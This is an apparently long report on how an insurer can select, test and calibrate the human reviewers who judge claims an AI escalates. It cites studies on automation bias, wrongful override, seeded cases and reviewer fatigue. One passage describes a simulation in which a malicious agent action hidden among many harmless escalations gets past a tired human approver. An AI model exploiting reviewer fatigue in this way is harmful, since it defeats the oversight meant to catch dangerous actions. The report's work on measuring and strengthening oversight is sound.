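Rastogi and colleagues asked authors at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference, how likely their own papers were to be accepted. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted about 26% of papers. The researchers used authors' roles in the review process to compare levels of seniority. Authors invited to be meta-reviewers, who oversee other reviewers, had an average error of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for those invited as ordinary reviewers. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

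The error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. It reflects both calibration and the ability to tell strong papers from weak ones. An author who knew only the usual acceptance rate and answered "25%" for every paper would have scored about 0.19, much better than either group.

People in charge can be overconfident about their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, trial leaders gave their trials, on average, a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients and a 72% chance of finishing on time. In fact, 43% recruited enough and 13% finished on time. The leaders were still moderately good at telling which trials would meet their main scientific goal. These figures do not show whether junior staff would have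 forecast better.

Both examples involve hopes for one's own work, which a claims reviewer does not normally have. Mandel and Barnes's analysts, who forecast other people's actions, were underconfident, and the experienced analysts were as underconfident as the inexperienced ones. Their stated probabilities were typically about 11 percentage points too cautious on harder forecasts, compared with 4 points on easier ones. In other studies, people have usually been more overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were careful because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers.

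Among the surgeons treating amputation patients, consultants were better calibrated than trainees on deaths but worse on complications. Consultants predicted 1.8 times as many deaths within 30 days as occurred, and trainees predicted 2.2 times as many. For complications, consultants predicted 1.7 times the true number and trainees predicted 1.5 times.

Reviewers' confidence may predict accuracy better than their seniority does if the question is specific enough. In the wound study, clinicians who were confident in their ability to detect maceration were right 84% of the time, and the others 75%. In the Great Barrier Reef study, self-ratings on broader subjects did not predict accuracy. An insurer could therefore ask reviewers how sure they are about a particular leak, but it has no good reason to give an answer extra weight because it comes from a manager.

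### When experience builds skill

Years of practice improve judgement only if people can learn from them. People need a regular environment, in which the same signs tend to go with the same outcomes, and feedback on whether they were right. Weather forecasters have both. Burgman and colleagues explain that each forecast has a known author and is shown to be right or wrong within days. By contrast, they say, experts may perform poorly where feedback is weak or the situation is new.

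Many professionals get feedback that teaches them little. Mandel and Barnes note that a physician whose patient recovers is unlikely to question the original forecast, even if it was wrong. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. An adjuster who refuses a claim for a slow leak may hear nothing more, either because the refusal was right or because the policyholder gave up. After 20 years of such cases, the adjuster may have become quick and confident without becoming more accurate.

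Feedback can improve accuracy much faster than years of service. In the UK study where trainees beat consultants, researchers told the surgeons what had happened to a first set of patients, then asked them to predict complications in a second set. Their discrimination rose from 0.78 to 0.90. The second set may have been easier, but the gain was larger than most gaps between consultants and trainees.

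Experience may also help people benefit from feedback. According to *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, readers who had been screening mammograms for longer improved their detection rates more after taking part in test sets. Specificity fell as detection improved, so some readers may have become more willing to call a case suspicious. The same kind of shift can make an experienced person look skilled on only one type of case. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, physicians who had led research were better at spotting exaggerated conclusions but also tended to be too critical of properly written abstracts.

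Escalation makes learning harder because it tends to remove the regular cases. If the AI settles the 9,000 claims it is confident about, reviewers see only the unusual ones, and their experience of ordinary claims slowly goes out of date. Yang and colleagues cite a study of colonoscopy in which detection of precancerous growths worsened with AI assistance, most likely because the doctors had lost some of their skill. Promotion can have a similar effect, since a head of claims may have been an excellent adjuster ten years ago but have judged few claims since.

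### What to infer from a job title

Suppose the insurer has no scores yet and the AI escalates the disputed water claim. Four people are free to review it: a trainee in her third month, an adjuster with six years of experience and a qualification in building damage, a supervisor with 20 years of service, and the head of claims.

The insurer has reason to pass over the trainee, because new mammogram readers missed more cancers and trainee surgeons were usually worse than consultants at distinguishing between cases. The insurer also has reason to favour the adjuster's qualification if it covers this kind of damage, though a general management qualification would not count. These studies don't justify choosing the head of claims over the adjuster for the question about the pipe.

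To choose between the adjuster and the supervisor, the insurer should check how many water damage claims each has judged in the past year, and how often each found out what was behind the wall. A supervisor who regularly reads engineers' reports on past claims may well be the better choice, but one who mainly approves holidays and payments probably isn't, despite the longer service.

If the insurer still wants to give standing some weight, the weight should be small. Suppose its reviewers' accuracy on escalated claims has a standard deviation of five percentage points, so about two-thirds of them are within five points of the average. If standing and accuracy correlate at 0.2, close to the average in Burgman and colleagues' workshops, a reviewer whose standing is one standard deviation above average would be expected to be only 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point more accurate than average. That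 is ten fewer errors per 1,000 claims, and a busy manager could easily lose that advantage by spending less time on each file.

The insurer can therefore start by assigning cases by availability among reviewers who are past their first years and handle similar claims, which also gives it a record for each of them. If every hard claim went to the head of claims, the insurer would never find out whether the adjuster was better.

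## How reviewers behave once they have seen the AI's answer

A reviewer's measured accuracy depends partly on whether they see the AI's answer. When the AI escalates an insurance claim, it may already have a tentative answer, such as "refuse, 62% sure", and the insurer has to decide whether to show it to the reviewer. A reviewer who sees the answer may follow it when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or replace a correct answer with an incorrect one, which is called wrongful override.

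Automation bias also includes missing problems that the AI did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, distinguishes this mistake from following incorrect advice. An adjuster makes it by checking the two concerns on the AI's list and overlooking a forged invoice that isn't on it. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez describes a small experiment with ten NHS breast-screening readers. On cases where the AI missed the cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them.

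### Why one accuracy score is not enough

Suppose reviewers can only pay or refuse a claim, so rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one. The AI's tentative answers are right on 700 of the 1,000 escalated claims. Carla trusts the AI, so she overrides only 2% of its right answers (14 claims) but follows 60% of its wrong ones (180 claims), making 194 errors in total. David is sceptical, so he overrides 20% of the right answers (140 claims) but follows only 18% of the wrong ones (54 claims), which also adds up to 194 errors.

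If the AI changes and their habits stay the same, their results diverge:

| AI's right answers among 1,000 escalated claims | Carla's errors | David's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 310 | 190 |
| 700 | 194 | 194 |
| 900 | 78 | 198 |

An insurer that records only that its reviewers are each about 81% accurate cannot tell which of them will do better after the next software update. It needs to know what share of the AI's right answers each reviewer overrides and what share of the wrong ones they follow.

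Training may make reviewers less likely to follow an AI's incorrect advice without making them more likely to accept its correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants could change their answer after seeing a recommendation from an AI decision aid. The rate of automation bias, or following incorrect advice, was 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among the public. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice.

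### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. For each mammogram, they saw a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

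| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of the very experienced group, whose members averaged more than 15 years of experience. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they followed it less often than the other radiologists did but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the figures do not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without one.

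Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated and that 12 wrong suggestions in 40, or 30%, is far more than a system in clinical use would make. That objection is fair for routine screening, but an AI escalates the cases that are hard for it, and the insurer's AI is also wrong on 30% of those. If the radiologists' rates held for escalated cases, the three groups would be right on about 62%, 64% and 71% of them, and the AI alone on 70%. However, the radiologists had reason to trust the system because its first ten suggestions were correct, whereas a reviewer who receives an escalated claim knows that the AI had low confidence.

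A more recent experiment found no such effect among its most experienced readers. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The radiologists were grouped by experience into three groups of three, and each group gave 30 ratings of these false findings. The inexperienced group rated 19 of the 30 as certainly not aneurysms without the AI, but only 7 with it. For the moderately experienced group, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance. For the very experienced group, it was 19 both times.

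Three people are too few to show that experts are immune. The tasks also differed. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and recognise a looping blood vessel, but has less to check when given a suggested BI-RADS category. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its answers became harder to verify, which would fit both results. This suggests that an experienced insurance adjuster will more easily reject "the photograph shows rust on the joint" than "probably a slow leak".

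A reviewer who recognises an AI's error may still act on it for fear of the consequences of disagreeing. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding for legal reasons even when they doubted it. Sánchez notes that a doctor could face liability either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

### Language models and senior professionals

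Large language models write fluently, which may make their wrong answers more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

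Physicians who saw error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This difference is an average over all six cases, so it was probably larger on the three with errors. The training did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

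Senior specialists sometimes reject the AI's answer too readily. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an image-recognition system's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. When they had first disagreed with the AI, professors accepted its recommendation in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. But the professors did not reliably judge when to reject it, as their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they did so. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 15, so not all of those were necessarily wrongful overrides.

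Wrongful override could also explain a result from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of written cases, but physicians with access to it scored only 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though they did not test this.

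### Arbitration in breast screening

The largest of these studies of experts overruling an AI comes from the NHS breast screening programme in the UK, where the process closely resembles escalation. Two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, an arbitration panel decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some centres also send the panel every case that both readers want to recall.

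In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if Google's mammography AI replaced the second reader. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, and knew from 39 months of follow-up which women were later diagnosed with cancer. They kept the original first reader's decision, added the AI's, and applied each centre's arbitration rule. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated the cases afresh. For comparison, these readers also arbitrated the cases that the two original human readers had sent to the panel.

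The arbiters were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers, all accredited by the screening programme. They had 3 to 36 years of experience, averaging 13.5, and read an average of 6,000 examinations a year. Only one had used AI before. For the study, each watched a ten-minute video about the system and worked through 100 training cases that showed the AI's decision and the correct one. Warren and colleagues paired them mainly by working pattern, as in ordinary arbitration.

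| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity before arbitration | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| One human reader and the AI | 65.4% | 49.2% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the figures before arbitration, a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her. Sensitivity is low throughout because the cancers counted include those that appeared between screenings or at the next screening three years later, many of which the original readers had no realistic chance of seeing.

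Adding the AI raised sensitivity by 9.7 percentage points before arbitration but by only 1.2 points after it. The final result with the AI was no worse than with two human readers. The arbiters correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had recalled a woman without cancer, but they also overruled it in 93 cases where it had recalled a woman with cancer. The original screening had found 13 of those cancers, 28 appeared between screenings, and 52 were found at the next screening.

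All 93 count as wrongful overrides, but they were not all poor judgements. Warren and colleagues had the cancer's true location for 84 of the women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
| One of several cancers, but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

In the last group, the AI was right to recall the woman but marked the wrong place, so arbiters who saw nothing suspicious there judged the mark correctly. In the other 48 cases, the AI marked at least one real cancer, and the arbiters dismissed it.

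Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why arbiters overruled the AI. About 75% of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram for comparison, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. The AI does not analyse earlier images, so arbiters who saw no change may have felt safe overruling it. The AI also made an average of 1.27 false marks per case in this group, compared with 0.52 for women with cancer overall, and it showed no confidence score. Distrust of machines cannot be the whole explanation, because arbitration also lowered sensitivity when both readers were human.

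The arbiters stopped about 25 needless recalls for every cancer they dismissed. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much worse a delayed diagnosis is than a needless recall, which is a policy choice. An insurer faces a similar choice when reviewers reject the AI's suspicions of fraud. It would also need follow-up like Warren and colleagues' to learn about the frauds its reviewers had dismissed.

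Choosing more senior arbiters would not obviously help, because these arbiters were already experienced specialists. Some NHS services use radiographers to read mammograms but not to arbitrate, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). A service could check this profession-based rule by measuring how accurately radiographers arbitrate.

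### Who gains from the AI's help

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined whether experience or skill predicts who uses AI well. If either did, an insurer could choose reviewers without testing them alongside the AI. In the study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. They measured error as the difference between a radiologist's estimate and the reference probability, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

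Yu and colleagues found that the AI helped some radiologists and harmed others. Its effect ranged from raising error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4, while unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who gained, either separately or together. Unaided skill did not predict it either, once skill and gain were measured on separate sets of cases.

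The effect of the AI's estimate on radiologists depended on how wrong it was. Their errors fell by 0.7 points on average when the estimate was within 20 points of the truth, but rose by nearly 17 when it was off by more than 80.

These results could be consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience gives some protection, because Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong advice together. Less experienced people may gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice. Kim and colleagues' inexperienced readers show how this could happen. With the AI, their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the fall could be due to chance.

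Unaided skill is still useful for choosing a reviewer. Radiologists who were more accurate alone were generally more accurate with the AI, though for 3 of the 15 findings the link was too weak to detect. An insurer wants the reviewer who is most accurate with the AI, who may not be the one who improves most. It can therefore use an unaided test to shortlist candidates, but should make the final choice from results under working conditions. Yu and colleagues likewise recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI in a realistic simulation before deciding who should have it.

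The insurer's test needs to match the real queue's screen and time limit, and the AI needs to err about as often in the test as it does on escalated claims. If the AI were right on 95% of the test claims, Carla would score 95% and David 80%, even though they are equally accurate on escalated claims.

### Ways to present a case

The insurer can also influence reviewers by changing what they see and when. The simplest protection against automation bias is to hide the AI's answer. The reviewer then gives an independent opinion, which lets the insurer measure that person's own accuracy. However, the reviewer can no longer use the AI's answer to catch mistakes. In the ear study, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so hiding it would have led to more errors overall. The balance may differ for escalated claims, because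 the AI is wrong more often on those.

A compromise is to ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this order reduced over-reliance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read mammograms alone and then with the AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings, and their sensitivity, measured against an expert consensus, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. This suggests that reviewers can still benefit from the AI's answer after making their own judgement, but the study did not compare this order with showing the AI's output first.

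Committing to a judgement first may make people too slow to change their minds. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions clearly helped physicians before they had formed a hypothesis but did little afterwards. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so the best order is unsettled. Where wrong answers are common, as on escalated claims, an insurer has more reason to ask for the reviewer's judgement first. It then also has a record of the reviewer's verdict before and after seeing the AI's answer, and once it learns the truth, it can count how often that answer corrected or misled each reviewer.

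Spitzer and colleagues tested whether explanations help by giving 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The ranges below depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
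| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did agree with wrong answers less often than those who saw the list of five, but about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the reasoning mostly made radiologists more willing to accept right answers. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it gave step-by-step reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, the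 reasoning gave no significant advantage.

Other explanations have failed to protect people from the AI's errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. An insurer should therefore show reviewers evidence they can check quickly, such as the relevant photograph and policy clause, instead of a paragraph arguing for refusal.

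Hiding only the fact that the advice came from an AI would achieve little. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A manager's opinion may also sway a reviewer. If the head of claims writes "looks like a slow leak to me" on the file before the reviewer opens it, the reviewer may repeat that judgement instead of making an independent one.

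Small differences in effort also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. If a reviewer can accept the AI's answer with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the insurer is encouraging automation bias. The insurer should ask for a short reason in both cases.

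### How volume tires reviewers

An AI can reduce work at one stage of review and add it at another. In Warren and colleagues' study, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary human readings of the cases the AI could process. But arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at one centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. More than nine in ten arbitrations concerned women without cancer. The arbiters therefore had to stay alert for the few cancers among many false alarms, and Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads.

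Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how such fatigue could make more escalation less safe. The setting is a coding agent that asks a person to approve risky actions, such as deleting files. Turan assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases, called the capacity, and then becomes less reliable with each further case:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (cases reviewed − capacity), but never below 0.2

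A reviewer with a capacity of 25 cases catches every dangerous action among the first 25, half of those around the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this rule to 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to classify. When all the actions were escalated, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When 64% of the actions were escalated, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired when they arrived.

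This is a model, not a human study. Turan chose the shape of the curve without fitting it to data from real people, and the finding that escalation can go too far follows directly from that choice. The risk is still worth testing, including the possibility that someone might exploit reviewers' fatigue on purpose. In another simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time, but when it escalated 26%, the reviewer always caught it. A fraudster could try this on an insurer by submitting many odd but valid small claims before a large false one.

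Fatigue also limits how far an insurer can rely on its best reviewer. If that person takes 700 of the 1,000 escalated claims over 20 working days, they will judge 35 a day, which takes three and a half hours at six minutes per claim. Their accuracy on a test of ten claims is weak evidence of their accuracy on the 35th claim of the day. The insurer can check for fatigue by comparing the reviewer's accuracy early and late in the day, provided the later claims are not harder.

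## Collecting cases with known answers

An insurer can count a reviewer's errors only on claims whose right answer it knows, and for most escalated claims it never finds out. Researchers call the answer that counts as right the reference standard. An insurer can get one in five ways, each with its own typical error:

| Source of the answer | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases, hidden in the ordinary queue | Preparing believable cases and keeping them secret | The cases are too easy, or reviewers recognise them |
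| Test sets, taken apart from daily work | Hours of every reviewer's time | Scores may say little about daily work |
| Blind re-review by a panel | Several experts' time on each case | The panel's mistakes count as the truth |
| Later outcomes | Months or years of waiting | The truth emerges for only some decisions |
| Agreement among reviewers | Several reviews of the same case | A shared error looks like accuracy |

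### Seeded cases in airport baggage

A seeded case is a case with a known answer that the insurer places, unmarked, in a reviewer's ordinary queue. The reviewer judges it with the usual screen, time limit and fatigue, so the score reflects working conditions.

Many airports do this with threat image projection, which tests the screeners who watch baggage X-rays. It works as follows:

1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items.
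2. While a screener inspects passengers' bags, the software projects an item from the library into 1% to 4% of the X-ray images.
3. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
4. The software immediately reveals whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further.
5. The software records each projection as a hit or a miss. The screener's score is the share of hits over a period such as six months.

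At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest study of whether the scores measure skill, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. The screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores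 therefore measure some real skill at detecting prohibited items, although an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

A score also has to be repeatable. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 projections per screener, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from true differences between screeners and 30% from chance. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for someone, required 214. If an insurer seeded cases with known answers as 3% of the 700 claims a reviewer judges each month, collecting 214 judgments would take about ten months.

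Easy cases lengthen the wait for reliable scores. Over the four years, the number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 as the average hit rate climbed to about 90%. When nearly all screeners find nearly all the threats, their scores can't separate the good from the very good. The screeners may have improved or learned the library, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of it every year. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) reported the same problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. With a standard library for cabin baggage, screeners' hit rates on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. The correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen with a harder library for hold baggage.

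Projections can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projections, and 34% showed a visible flaw, such as an item that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This may be one reason screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied caught a larger share of projections than of real items. A screener who scores 90% on projections will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

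Finally, a hit rate doesn't include false alarms. Among the cabin baggage screeners Hofer and Schwaninger studied, the rate of alarms on bags without a projection ranged from 0% to 19%. A screener who stops every fifth bag will catch more projections without being better at recognising a bomb. The hold baggage system avoids this by showing complete images of prepared bags, half of them harmless.

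### Seeding an insurer's queue

An insurer can make seeded claims from closed ones. It might take an old water claim where a builder opened the wall, change the names and dates, and remove everything learned after the original decision. It should seed both valid and invalid claims, and attach AI answers that are wrong about as often as those in the real queue. The software has to withdraw each seeded claim after the reviewer's verdict, before anyone pays it or writes to the fictitious policyholder.

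Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded claims, but not which ones they are. Immediate feedback, as at airports, helps people learn, but Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no projection. An insurer could avoid this by giving reviewers their results once a month.

In their August 2026 framework for systems of several AI agents, Reid and colleagues recommend seeding the approval stream with synthetic failures, outputs known to be bad or replays of near misses, and measuring how many are caught by the people who approve agents' actions. The organisation knows the right answer for a synthetic failure because it built the case. For a case from past activity, someone with enough time and resources first has to work out the answer. The organisation then compares that answer with what reviewers catch under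 their normal load. Reid and colleagues would track this detection rate alongside measures such as the time spent on each case and the share of overrides. If reviewers have more work than they can sustain, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

### Test sets and the PERFORMS scheme

With a test set, every reviewer judges the same cases, so nobody scores well by getting easy ones. The insurer also gets all its results at once. But 60 claims at six minutes each take six hours of every reviewer's time, and people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

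In the UK, everyone who reads mammograms for breast screening must take part in a national scheme called PERFORMS. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, describe its test sets of 60 cases, which are available twice a year and include more difficult cancers than readers would normally see. Because the screening programme also records readers' real results, researchers can check how well the test scores match those results.

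In an abstract published in *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019), Chen, James and colleagues compared 447 readers' test scores with three years of their real screening results. The scores measured how well readers told cancers from other cases. Their correlation with real cancer detection rates was statistically significant but weak (0.19), accounting for less than 4% of the variation in those rates. The scores had practically no correlation with how often readers recalled women for further tests (−0.06). If an insurer's test also had a correlation of 0.19 with reviewers' real performance, the higher scorer in a random pair would be the better reviewer about 56% of the time, which is no better than peer status did in Burgman and colleagues' workshops.

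The true link is probably stronger, because real detection rates are also noisy. A reader who examines 6,000 women a year would find about 140 cancers in three years, and chance alone could easily add or remove a dozen. The number of cancers present also varies with who attends.

An earlier abstract by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, reached a more confident conclusion from similar evidence. Among 533 readers, they compared the share of recalled women who had cancer with the equivalent share in the test. They call the correlation "strong", but it was 0.141 on a scale where 1 means both measures put the readers in the same order. At that value, the test would put two randomly chosen readers in the right order about 57% of the time.

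PERFORMS is more convincing as a way to find readers who need help. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen and James, 2020) reports that readers whom the scheme flagged as outliers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. In this study, readers' recall rates in practice did correlate with their recall rates in the test, so an insurer that worries about wrongful refusals should score refusals separately rather than rely on one overall figure.

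Miglioretti and colleagues report that earlier studies of mammography test sets had inconsistent results, possibly because the samples were small and the tests differed. An insurer can reasonably use a test set to exclude weak reviewers, but a small difference in scores is a poor reason to prefer one competent reviewer to another.

### Panels, and how rank gets back in

When no physical evidence will ever turn up for a claim, the insurer can have a panel judge it again. Each member should work alone, with ample time, and without seeing the first reviewer's name or verdict or the AI's answer. If three members each spend 30 minutes on each of 100 claims, the panel needs 150 hours, while the original reviews took 10. The insurer should pick these claims at random, because a panel that sees only claims that led to a complaint will miss the errors that nobody noticed.

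A panel's verdict is still an opinion, so it matters who sits on the panel. Suppose the insurer appoints the head of claims and two supervisors, and all three believe that rust on a joint proves a slow leak. This belief makes the panel wrong on 10 of the 100 claims in a test. A third supervisor shares the belief and also makes 10 mistakes on other claims. An adjuster judges the rusty joints correctly but makes 10 mistakes on other claims.

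| Reviewer | True accuracy | Score against the senior panel |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor who shares the panel's belief | 80% | 90% |
| Adjuster who does not | 90% | 80% |

The insurer would send its hardest claims to the supervisor and believe that it was following the evidence. Its routing rule would not mention rank, but people would get higher scores for thinking like their managers.

The known answers often depend partly on the judgment of senior staff. For a mammogram test described in *Surgical and Radiology Trainees' Proficiency in Reading Mammograms*, biopsies confirmed the cancers, but at least two senior radiologists had to agree, over two rounds of screening, that the other cases were free of cancer. If those radiologists had missed a cancer both times, the test would have penalised a trainee who spotted it. Requiring two rounds reduces this risk, because a growing cancer becomes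 easier to see.

The insurer should therefore choose panel members for their record on claims where someone opened the wall, whatever their rank. It can also check how much the standard depends on who sets it. *Inconsistencies in rater-based assessments mainly affect borderline candidates* studied exam candidates for whom no true result existed. The researchers used the majority verdict of ten independent examiners, then repeated the calculation with only the five experienced examiners and with only the five most confident. If reviewers' scores change greatly when the insurer drops the managers from its panel, the panel's opinion isn't a safe standard.

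### Later outcomes and the missing-outcome problem

Later events sometimes show the correct answer, so no panel has to decide it. In one set of mammograms used in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019), a woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 12 months, and as free of cancer if none appeared for two years. This standard doesn't depend on anyone's rank, but it is slow. *Look how far we have come* explains that screening finds only about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women in rich countries, so an audit can take several years to collect enough data to classify a reader.

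A more serious difficulty is the missing-outcome problem, where people learn the truth about only some of their decisions. If the insurer pays a water claim, a builder opens the wall and sends photographs with the invoice, but if it refuses the claim, it may hear nothing.

Suppose Elena and Farid each judge 100 claims, of which 60 are valid:

| | Elena | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims paid | 58 | 38 |
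| Invalid claims paid | 12 | 2 |
| Invalid claims refused | 28 | 38 |
| Valid claims refused | 2 | 22 |
| Accuracy on all claims | 86% | 76% |
| Accuracy on paid claims | 83% | 95% |

The insurer learns the truth only about paid claims, so Farid looks much better even though he makes ten more errors. Appeals don't solve the problem, because the policyholders who appeal are not a random sample. They may have larger losses, better evidence or more patience than the rest.

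Farid's record on paid claims could also belong to an excellent reviewer. If only 40 of his 100 claims had been valid, he would have wrongly refused just two and been right 96% of the time. The insurer can't tell these situations apart if a supervisor chooses who gets which claim, for example by giving Farid the suspicious ones.

Random assignment removes much of this uncertainty, because it gives both reviewers about the same number of valid claims, even if nobody knows what that number is. Call it V. Each reviewer's errors are then:

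errors = invalid claims paid + (V − valid claims paid)

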